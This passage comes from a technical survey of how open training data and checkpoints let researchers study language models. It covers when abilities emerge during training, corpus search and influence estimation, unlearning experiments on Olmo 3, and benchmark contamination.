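where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. The runs thus became less alike in their individual answers even as they improved. Perhaps young models agree because they all lean on how common each word is, and later pick up habits that depend more on the seed. For a claim about when a general ability appears, one run is probably a reasonable guide. For a claim about why a model got a particular question wrong, it is a poor one.

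The team link step 1,000 to the formation of induction heads, but their tests address this only loosely because they evaluated the models at steps 1,000 and 3,000 and not in between. Repeating the induction-head analysis at step 2,000 for all ten seeds would improve the tests with little extra work, since the checkpoints already exist.

### When a model encodes something before it can express it

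Most of these timelines depend on a model's outputs, and that can mislead. The last operation in a language model is the *readout*, which turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If $h$ is the list of final activations and $w_v$ is the row of readout weights for token $v$, the score is $h \cdot w_v$. If $h'$ and $w'_v$ are the same quantities at a later checkpoint, the score has changed by

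$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w'_v - w_v).$$

The first term is zero if the activations stayed the same, and the second is zero if the readout did.

A model can therefore start to answer correctly because its activations improved, its readout improved, or both, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases.

He and colleagues separated them at 32 checkpoints each of Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights and a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model. For verb agreement in the largest Pythia model, they trained a probe to tell from the final activations whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 512 the probe was nearly perfect while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance, so the information was present before the model could use it to answer. Substituting the readout from another intermediate checkpoint didn't help,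 even when they picked the best one after seeing the results.

Another of their results is less secure. When they fed the 1-billion-weight model's activations from step 1,000 into its finished readout, accuracy on verb agreement rose from 80% to 92.5%. But activations and readout share a coordinate system that can shift during training. After the researchers rotated the finished readout to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%.

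To see when the readout itself develops, they trained one sparse dictionary per model on the readout weights from all 32 checkpoints at once. It works much like a sparse autoencoder, but on weights instead of activations. Leaving out a constant, it rebuilds the row for token $v$ at checkpoint $t$ as

$$\hat{x}_v^{(t)} = \sum_f a_{v,f}^{(t)} D_f^{(t)},$$

where $D_f^{(t)}$ is the direction of feature $f$ at that checkpoint and $a_{v,f}^{(t)}$ is how strongly the token uses it. Most of these strengths are zero. For a given token and feature, the strength is the same at every checkpoint where the feature is active, so "feature 12" keeps its identity throughout training. Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint would not allow this comparison, since two of them can find different features even in the same model. The method also needs no text, only the checkpoints.

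In all three Pythia models, the readout changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. During and just before this period, word categories such as animal nouns became recognisable from the readout weights. The OLMo 2 model changed most at a similar stage, between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but this was not clearly distinguishable from chance ($p = 0.12$). Checkpoint spacing also limits this result, because only two of the 32 checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, fall inside the Pythia window. In the 1-billion-weight model, 24% of features seemed to peak early and then decay, but that share dropped to 0.02% when the team refitted the dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256.

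They then tested whether how fast the readout learns affects when an ability appears. They trained small models of 31 million weights from the same starting point on Pythia's first 10 billion tokens, changing only the size of the readout's updates. The readout's features typically peaked at step 128 with updates a quarter of the normal size, step 64 with normal updates, and step 32 with updates four times the normal size. With larger updates, the models also began to express what their activations contained sooner. Yet the models' final losses were all within 0.06 nats of one another. These were single runs of very small models, in which the readout holds about 42% of the weights, compared with about 10% in the 1-billion-weight Pythia. The size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

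The readout's window runs from about 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the window in which induction heads form. Researchers compute prefix matching from a head's attention, which comes before the readout, but they use the loss, which depends on the readout, to compute the gain from context. The two measures could therefore change at different times for reasons unrelated to the heads. Reporting a probe alongside the model's own accuracy, as He and colleagues recommend, would guard against this.

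### Olmicro, a successor to Pythia

Much of this work relies on Pythia, whose models are now old and weak. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, points out that the largest Pythia model scores at around chance on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and can process only 2,048 tokens at once. Researchers therefore can't use Pythia to study how a model learns to answer such exam questions. The Pythia models were also only pretrained, so their checkpoints can't show what changes during midtraining or training on long documents.

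Ai2's replacement, Olmicro, is a set of five fully open models with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion weights. Each was pretrained on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on its size, then midtrained on 100 billion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion to extend the length of text it can process to about 64,000 tokens. Even the smallest scores well above chance on multiple-choice questions. The largest averages 56.5 on Ai2's set of tests, about the same as SmolLM3 3B, which trained on more than twice as many tokens.

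Ai2 released 1,707 checkpoints across the five models and three stages. It saved one every 1,000 steps, except in the long-document stage, where it saved the four smaller models every 5,000 steps. It also released the training data, code and test results, and it lists training logs and shorter experiments with the architecture as well. Researchers can use the checkpoints to trace when an ability appears or to start new training runs. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, so a well-equipped university group could repeat the whole run and save checkpoints more often. Pretraining the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines.

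Pythia is still better for some questions, though. It has ten checkpoints in the first 512 steps, while Olmicro's regular schedule has none. All Pythia models also trained on about the same number of tokens. Larger Olmicro models trained on more tokens than smaller ones, so a difference between two finished Olmicro models could come from size or from the amount of training.

The designs also differ, in that only 20% of Olmicro's layers use full attention. The rest are recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward from token to token. Induction heads as Olsson and colleagues defined them can exist only in the attention layers. Their experiment with blended keys suggests that one attention layer is enough if something else supplies information about the previous token. A recurrent layer might well do that, and researchers could use Olmicro's checkpoints to test whether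 it does.

### From the date of a change to its cause

Checkpoints show when something in a model changed, but they don't by themselves show which data caused the change. Between two of Pythia's regular checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart, a model trains on more than a million sequences of text. A researcher can list all of them, but any of them might have contributed. Earlier text might have contributed too, because a mechanism can build up gradually before it has a measurable effect.

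A change during training could come from the training schedule rather than from particular texts. Pythia's developers gradually raised the size of the updates at the start of training, and this warm-up ended at step 1,430, inside the window for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues looked for a scheduled change that matched the window in their own models and found none. In their small models, He and colleagues halved the length of the warm-up, and the readout's features peaked at the same step as before, but they did not test induction heads.

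There is some indirect evidence about the data's role in forming induction heads. Olsson and colleagues trained some small models on a different dataset and saw the same abrupt change. In the PolyPythias runs, models that received the text in different batches went through similar phases at similar times. A few special documents are therefore unlikely to trigger the change. A more plausible cause is something nearly all text has in common, such as repeated names and phrases.

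Other changes seem to depend more on what the corpus contains. Biderman and colleagues counted how often the terms in a set of test questions occurred in Pythia's training data and compared the counts with accuracy at successive checkpoints. In models with 2.8 billion weights or more, accuracy began to correlate with these counts only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. Finding this required both the checkpoints and the corpus, but it is still a correlation and doesn't show which of the documents containing a term, if any, taught the model to answer the question.

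## How can a model's behaviour be traced to the text it was trained on?

Researchers who have a model's training corpus can look for the source of a behaviour by searching the corpus for text that matches the model's output, or by estimating which documents changed the model's weights in ways that made that output more likely. The two methods may identify different documents, because a document that influenced the output need not share its wording, and a matching document may not have influenced it.

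### Searching a trillion tokens

Reading a corpus from beginning to end for every search is far too slow when the corpus has trillions of tokens. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that works at the scale of a trillion tokens. The engine uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there.

Take a corpus of nine words: "the king saw the queen and the king left". Sorting its nine positions alphabetically gives this list:

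| Row | Position in the corpus | Text that begins there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the king left |
| 2 | 8 | king left |
| 3 | 2 | king saw the queen and the king left |
| 4 | 9 | left |
| 5 | 5 | queen and the king left |
| 6 | 3 | saw the queen and the king left |
| 7 | 7 | the king left |
| 8 | 1 | the king saw the queen and the king left |
| 9 | 4 | the queen and the king left |

Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. "The king", for example, occupies rows 7 and 8. To find the start of this block, the program checks the middle row, works out whether the phrase belongs above or below it, and ignores the other half. It repeats this until one row is left, then finds the end of the block in the same way. Each search takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons for a corpus of $N$ tokens, or about 40 for a trillion. The program then gets the count from the row numbers, here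 $8 - 7 + 1 = 2$, without reading the matches.

The method works for phrases of any length, whereas older indexes stored counts only for phrases up to a fixed length, such as five words. But the index needs an entry for every token, so it takes up more disk space than the corpus.

### Counting drug names in Olmo 3's corpus

Counting how often a word appears in the training corpus can help explain a model's behaviour. Many drug names have a standard ending that indicates the drug's type, such as "-cillin" for penicillin antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that language models often treat an invented drug like "dimicillin" as a real antibiotic. They wanted to know how often models also rely on the ending when the drug is real.

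They replaced the first part of each name, its ending, or both with meaningless letters, and recorded the probability $p$ that the model gave to the correct definition in a multiple-choice question. The share of the model's apparent knowledge that comes from the ending alone is

$$\text{affix score} = \frac{p_{\text{ending only}} - p_{\text{neither}}}{p_{\text{real name}} - p_{\text{neither}}},$$

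averaged over ten sets of replacements. If the model gives the definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 with only the ending intact and 0.1 with neither part, the affix score is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. A similar score measures the first part of the name. Whatever remains is the "holistic" score, for knowledge that the model shows only when it has the whole name.

The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct model relied mainly on the name's ending for 120 of 653 real drugs and on the whole name for 115. For another 384, it didn't reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense. Relying on the ending can lead to errors. In a second task, about whether a drug treats a given condition, antazoline had a high affix score, and the model described it as working like naphazoline, a different drug.

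Mo and colleagues then compared these scores with how often each drug's name occurs in Olmo 3's training corpus, leaving out the drugs that the model couldn't tell from nonsense. In the multiple-choice task, drugs with more frequent names tended to have higher holistic scores (a rank correlation of 0.17) and lower affix scores (−0.21). In the second task, the holistic score again tended to rise with frequency (0.19), but the affix score had no clear relationship with it (−0.06).

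These results fit the idea that a model guesses from the ending of a drug's name when the drug was rare in its training text. But the relationship is weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in ranks. Common drugs may also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how consistently websites describe them. The researchers found the same reliance on endings in Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, but they could compare results with training text only for Olmo.

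### Tracing an answer with OLMoTrace

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, extended infini-gram into a tool that shows training documents alongside a model's answer. It works in five steps:

1. **Find matching passages.** Starting from each token in the answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the corpus. This is quick with a suffix array, because the closest match is always directly above or below the place where the text would go in the sorted list. The program then drops any run that lies inside a longer one.
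2. **Keep the distinctive ones.** A run such as "in the middle of the" is too common to be informative. The program multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words.
3. **Retrieve documents.** For each remaining run, it fetches a limited number of the documents that contain it.
4. **Rank them.** It uses BM25, a standard formula that favours documents sharing many words with the query and gives more credit for rare words. Here the query is the user's prompt together with the model's answer.
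5. **Display the results.** It highlights the matching runs in the answer and lists the documents, so that the user can read each match in context.

OLMoTrace can show that a model has repeated a passage from its training data, and lets a user check where a surprising claim appears. But it misses text that differs slightly from the original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. On a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks in the results, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method for passages longer than 15 tokens. It scored higher than the competitor for passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. These tests were preliminary, but the weakness follows from how the tool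 works.

Matches may also be in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on OLMo 2 32B's answers to moral questions. Little of the text matched the training data word for word. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. Decisions are presumably short, which would account for some of this difference, but the matches still do little to explain why the model chose one answer over another.

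Finding a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin" and OLMoTrace lists ten pages containing that sentence. Thousands of other pages may state the same fact, many in different words, and the model would probably have answered the same way without those ten. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as causes of the output. The lack of a match is also inconclusive, because the model may have learned the fact from a paraphrase.

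### Estimating a document's influence

*Influence functions*, a technique from statistics, estimate how a model's loss on a test question would have changed if one training document had been given slightly more weight in training.

Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over $N$ documents. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on document $z$ at those weights. This is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss on $z$ would rise if that weight increased. Let $g_{\text{test}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the test question at the same weights.

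Now give document $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the average. The document pulls the model's weights in the direction that lowers its own loss, which is $-g_z$, until the rest of the corpus pulls back equally hard. The strength of that resistance depends on the Hessian, $H$, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The weights therefore change by

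$$\Delta\theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g_z,$$

where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of $H$. The loss on the test question changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\Delta\theta = -\varepsilon\, g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_z.$$

The influence score of document $z$ is $g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$, where $\top$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Giving the document more weight would lower the test loss if the score is positive and raise it if the score is negative. Removing the document corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/N$.

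For example, take a model with only two weights and a test question whose gradient is $(2, 1)$. Suppose the average loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ then divides the first number in a gradient by 4 and leaves the second alone.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(2, 1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
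| After multiplying by $H^{-1}$ | $(0.5, 1)$ | $(0.25, -1)$ |
| Influence score | $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1 = 2$ | $2 \times 0.25 + 1 \times (-1) = -0.5$ |
| Change in test loss if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $-0.02$ | $+0.005$ |

Document A helps with the test question, and document B hurts. Without the curvature, B's score would be $2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 1$, and B would seem helpful too.

### Making the estimates affordable

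For a model with 7 billion weights, each document's gradient is a list of 7 billion numbers, and the Hessian has 7 billion rows and columns. Nobody can store that matrix, let alone invert it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, a method that makes three main changes:

- It compresses each gradient by multiplying it by random numbers. This approximately preserves how similar two gradients are, though they become far shorter.
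- It replaces the Hessian with a much smaller approximation, calculated from the compressed gradients in one pass over the data.
- It scales each gradient to a length of one. Otherwise, documents with unusually large gradients could dominate the results for every question.

In the example above, TrackStar's approach would divide the first number in each gradient by 2, the square root of 4. The gradients for the test question and document A both become $(1, 1)$, and the gradient for B becomes $(0.5, -1)$. The approach would then scale each gradient to length one, which gives A a score of 1 and B a score of −0.32. The signs are the same as before, but the scores measure only how closely the document's and question's rescaled gradients point in the same direction, so they no longer predict the size of the change in loss.

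The developers tested TrackStar on models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on a corpus of 160 billion tokens. They could compare a question with every candidate document without first narrowing the list by keyword. The computation required still grows in proportion to the size of both the model and the corpus.

*TRAK* (2023), which describes an earlier attribution method, used a test in which researchers fine-tune a model on a set of short texts and identify the facts it gets right only afterwards. The attribution method then has to find the texts behind each new fact. Scoring it by whether it finds texts that state the fact assumes that the model learned the fact from those texts. The TrackStar experiments suggest that this assumption is often wrong. BM25, a keyword search method that does not use the model, was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while TrackStar was better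 at finding passages that made the correct answer more probable when the model trained on them for one more step. Ordinary search may therefore be better for finding a statement's likely source.

### Where does Olmo 3's social reasoning come from?

*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed use of TrackStar on a fully open model. The researchers wanted to know which parts of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus support social reasoning, such as working out why someone is upset, and whether the same parts support scientific reasoning.

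They chose four multiple-choice tests so that they could separate the subject from the type of ability:

| | Social | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | SocialIQA | ARC-Challenge |
| Knowledge | MMLU Social Sciences | MMLU STEM |

Removing repeated copies left 1.26 billion documents in the corpus. The team used existing classifiers to sort 1.1 billion of them into 24 topics, such as literature or health, and 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial. This produced 576 bins, the largest with over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest. The team took up to 10,000 documents from each bin, for a total of 5.68 million documents and about 10.5 billion tokens.

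For each test, the researchers averaged the gradients of the questions and scored every sampled document against that average. They then averaged the document scores within each bin, because they considered scores for single documents too noisy to interpret. They converted these bin averages to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a bin is above or below the average bin for that test.

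SocialIQA drew on different bins from the other three tests. Matlin and colleagues report on their project page that its scores across the 576 bins correlated at only 0.22 with those for ARC-Challenge, 0.09 with MMLU STEM and 0.06 with MMLU Social Sciences. The other three correlated with one another at 0.53 to 0.86. (Some passages of the paper give the lower figure as 0.76, which is inconsistent with the average the team reports elsewhere.) Social knowledge thus resembled science more than social reasoning. The most helpful format was customer support for SocialIQA and technical documentation for the other three tests.

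The bin of text that the classifiers had labelled as both literature and customer support stood out, with a z-score of +16.0 for SocialIQA but −1.9 for ARC-Challenge, −5.8 for MMLU STEM and −7.3 for MMLU Social Sciences. Despite its label, the text seems to consist largely of short, dialogue-heavy questions and answers from book clubs. A negative score means that the documents' gradients oppose those of the test questions, not that the text is harmful.

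The team also concluded that the social and scientific tests differ more for reasoning than for knowledge. The largest gap on any topic was 0.91 between the two reasoning tests (for literature) and 0.63 between the two knowledge tests (for software development). This conclusion is less convincing because each topic score is an average over 24 formats, so the one extreme bin contributes $(16.0 + 1.9)/24 \approx 0.75$ of the 0.91. The finding that SocialIQA is unlike the other tests is more secure, because it held up when the team repeatedly resampled the bins, and many of those samples would have left out the extreme one.

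Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) adds that dialogue-rich writing had more influence on both reasoning tests than on the knowledge tests. On ARC-Challenge, however, the literature and customer-support bin had a negative score both on questions the model got right (−0.8) and on those it got wrong (−6.8), so it was unhelpful in both cases, though less so for correct answers.

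### Testing the estimates by unlearning

To check whether the high-scoring documents really mattered, Matlin and colleagues made the model "unlearn" them. Unlearning is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents while trying to preserve its performance on others. Each update combined two gradients, both scaled to the same length:

$$g_{\text{update}} = \frac{g_{\text{retain}}}{\lVert g_{\text{retain}} \rVert} - \frac{g_{\text{forget}}}{\lVert g_{\text{forget}} \rVert}.$$

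Moving the weights against this direction lowers the loss on the documents to retain and raises it on those to forget. The team stopped when the model predicted the forgotten documents as poorly as it had originally predicted scrambled versions of them.

For each test and each of the 24 topics, they made the model unlearn the 200 documents with the highest influence scores. As a control, they made it unlearn 200 random documents from the same topic. They ran both with three random seeds, giving 72 pairs of runs per test. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost from unlearning the high-influence documents than from unlearning the random ones.

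| Test | Accuracy before unlearning | Median extra loss, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The influence scores clearly identified important documents for SocialIQA, though the effect was small. The evidence was weak for MMLU STEM, and MMLU Social Sciences showed no clear effect. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the supposedly influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. The team notes that ARC-Challenge scores hardly changed whatever the model unlearned, so the test may be hard to disrupt this way.

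Topic scores also poorly predicted which topics would do the most damage when unlearned. In separate runs with 2,000 documents per topic, unlearning text about education and jobs reduced the four benchmark scores most on average, including SocialIQA by 2.7 points. Unlearning random documents from the whole corpus reduced SocialIQA about as much as unlearning many individual topics did. Some of the damage therefore comes from the unlearning process itself, so the comparison with random documents from the same topic is the most informative.

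Matlin and colleagues also tested whether targeting a single topic would damage one ability and spare the others. They compared this with unlearning the most influential documents from the whole corpus, and measured selectivity as the damage to the intended test relative to the average damage to the other three. Even for SocialIQA, targeting one topic was 1.33 times as selective as using the whole corpus in one analysis but 0.60 times as selective in another. A developer couldn't yet rely on influence scores to remove one ability without damaging others.

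In August 2026, the team revised the paper's abstract to report tests on two other models with public training data, Comma v0.1 and DCLM-Baseline. The unlearning result held for both, but different parts of the corpus mattered in each, so the finding about book-club discussions may be specific to Olmo 3 and its data.

### Would retraining give the same answer?

Unlearning alters a model that has already trained on the documents, so the result can differ from a model that never saw them. Matlin and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, and their model had still been trained on related documents. A more direct test is to retrain the model without the documents.

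Influence estimates may disagree with retraining because the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the average gradient is zero, and that removing a document changes the weights only slightly. Developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) compared influence estimates with retraining and found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Those networks were much smaller than today's language models, and methods have improved since, so the result doesn't show how accurate TrackStar is.

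Retraining is also a noisy standard for measuring the effect of a single document. The PolyPythias experiments showed that models trained on the same corpus with different random seeds disagree on many individual questions. Removing one web page would probably make less difference than changing the seed, so researchers would need many runs to detect the page's effect.

Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that influence scores are approximate and don't prove that any particular document was necessary. They therefore average the scores over thousands of documents and check the averages by unlearning. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't correct an error that affects a whole bin in the same way. If the method overrates short dialogues, for instance, a bin full of them will score too highly no matter how many the team samples. The successful SocialIQA check makes such an error less likely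 for that test, but the other three tests lack comparable support.

### What sampling leaves out

The study used about 37,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips or their equivalent, including 20,000 to calculate the documents' gradients. The sample contained fewer than one in 200 of the 1.26 billion documents. Calculating gradients for all of them would take about 4.5 million hours at the same rate. The sample also left out the specialised collections of code, mathematics and reference text, which the classifiers had not sorted. Infini-gram, by contrast, can search every document once someone has built the index.

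Because the sample takes roughly equal numbers of documents from each bin, it also shows which kinds of text have the most influence per document, not which contributed most in total. The literature and customer-support bin contains only about 34,000 documents and 10 million tokens, out of roughly 2 trillion tokens in the sorted corpus. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by size, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from technical writing and tutorials. They defend equal sampling because a proportional sample would have left too few documents in many small bins for stable estimates. That is reasonable for comparing types of text, but the study doesn't show that Olmo 3 learned most of its social reasoning from conversations about books.

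The estimates also cover only pretraining data, so they leave out any social reasoning that Olmo 3 learned from post-training examples or preference data. The team calculated the test questions' gradients on the post-trained Instruct model, which follows the test format more reliably, but calculated the documents' gradients on the base model.

Even with these limits, the study needed the actual training corpus. The team notes that earlier researchers who used unlearning to study a model with private training data had to substitute other datasets, which may have differed from what the model was trained on. A high influence score for a substitute document could show that the text resembles something useful, but not that the model learned from it.

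## How does knowing the training data change what test scores mean?

A model can answer a test question correctly by using a general method or by recalling that question from its training data, as with the sum 18 + 24, and the output is the same either way. People normally treat test scores as evidence of a general method, so the scores can be misleading if the training data contains the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination.

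Take a test of 500 questions, 100 of which are in the training corpus. If a model gets 95% of the leaked questions right and 50% of the others, its score is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.95 + 400 \times 0.50}{500} = \frac{95 + 200}{500} = 59\%.$$

Researchers with access to the training data can find the 100 leaked questions and score the other 400 separately. Without that access, they see only the 59%, which a model that had seen none of the questions could also score. A model that scores 55% without having seen any of the questions would rank lower, although it would probably do better on new ones.

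Leaked questions can't always be separated from clean ones this easily. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that all the commonly used benchmarks it examined contain near-duplicate questions, or questions whose text gives away the answer to another. A leaked question can therefore help a model answer one that never leaked.

Leaks don't always raise scores. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3's results after midtraining with and without the contaminated data. Removing the data lowered some scores and did not change others. They detected a complete leak of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet the model trained on the leaked data did no better on those problems. Where a score fell, they thought the model might have lost useful practice as well as the chance to memorise answers, because they had removed each benchmark's practice questions along with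 its test questions.

### Paraphrased copies in Olmo 3's data

Developers usually look for leaked questions by searching for shared strings of words, which misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's data for *semantic duplicates*. They counted a training example as one if it was worded differently from a test question but learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. The study came from Arb Research, a research consultancy, and university collaborators.

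They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% random sample of its pretraining and midtraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For lists $a$ and $b$, the team measured

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Similar texts need not be duplicates, so the team had a language model judge up to 100 close matches for each question from each of five datasets. They checked the judge against their own labels for 190 pairs. It accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed 30.4% of one type of duplicate, so their counts are probably too low.

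They found at least one semantic duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the questions from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. Standard filters would have caught few of these duplicates. Olmo 3's filtering method removed 5.83% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces and 0.10% of those for MBPP, and all the methods they tried together removed only 10.87% and 0.57%. They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

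The broad definition of a duplicate matters most for MBPP. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code probably contains such a function. A human programmer who had written one before wouldn't be accused of cheating. The more useful question is whether training on duplicates raises the test score without improving the wider ability the test is supposed to measure.

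To find out, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on copies of half of a benchmark's questions, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and type of copy | Half with copies | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, rewritten | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
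| ZebraLogic, exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, rewritten | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

The results for exact copies of MBPP look like memorisation, since the gain barely reached the half of the questions that had not been copied. On MuSR, the gain spread fully to questions with no copies in the training data. Training on corpus text that was merely similar to MuSR questions changed accuracy by less than 3 points, so a shared topic doesn't explain the gain. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern *shallow generalisation*, where the model gets better at the benchmark but not at related ones.

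The evidence that the gains stay within a benchmark is weaker. The related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, compared with about 24% for guessing, so a real improvement might not have shown. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic tests school science, which is a different skill. The best-matched pair was MBPP and HumanEval, which both test short Python functions, and the rewritten copies raised scores on HumanEval more than on MBPP itself.

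The team also estimated the effect at a realistic rate of duplication. From the MBPP search, they calculated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given question. They then fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples, including 500 rewritten MuSR questions, four for each of 125 originals. After ten passes through the data, these models beat models trained on clean examples by 9.9 to 11.4 points on the 125 MuSR questions that had no copies in the training data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

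Semantic duplicates could plausibly add around ten points to a score on a test like MuSR. No one yet knows how much of the published progress on benchmarks they account for, and the simulation's result may not hold for pretraining, which uses far more text. Spiesberger and colleagues say that benchmark gains are partly shallow but not illusory. They also warn against treating Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated, since they could find the duplicates only because its data is public. The fine-tuning experiments did not require public training data, so the team could also compare clean and contaminated versions of two Qwen models, whose training data is private.

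Stricter filtering can remove problems that only resemble test questions. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) audited sixteen open collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, with about 1.67 million items. When a filter removed everything with a cosine similarity of 0.80 or more to a test question, 52 of 59 sampled removals were different problems. No threshold between 0.80 and 0.98 met the study's target of 90% precision. In the Olmo 3 search, by contrast, 60 to 85% of the programming matches above 0.8 were duplicates. Mathematics problems that look alike may have different solutions more often than programming problems do, in which case no single threshold would suit every subject.

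### Random rewards that improved Qwen

Contamination can also mislead researchers about whether a training method works. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a program normally rewards the model when its final answer is correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this check with a coin toss, so that each answer had a 50% chance of a reward, right or wrong. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model, rose by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

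The same approach almost never worked on other model families. When trained with random rewards, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models scored about the same or worse. Many researchers had been testing new reinforcement-learning methods mainly on Qwen, so some of these may have looked effective only because nearly anything improved Qwen's scores.

Shao and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning was bringing out habits from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, even when it can't run the code. On MATH-500, its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. But one of their results might also be a sign that test questions had leaked into the training data. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, random rewards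 added 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' data was collected, weak and spurious rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

#### The case for contamination

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a reply first posted in July 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models the beginning of test questions and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

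| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given only 60% of each question's text. This is hard to explain unless the questions were in its training data, probably with solutions.

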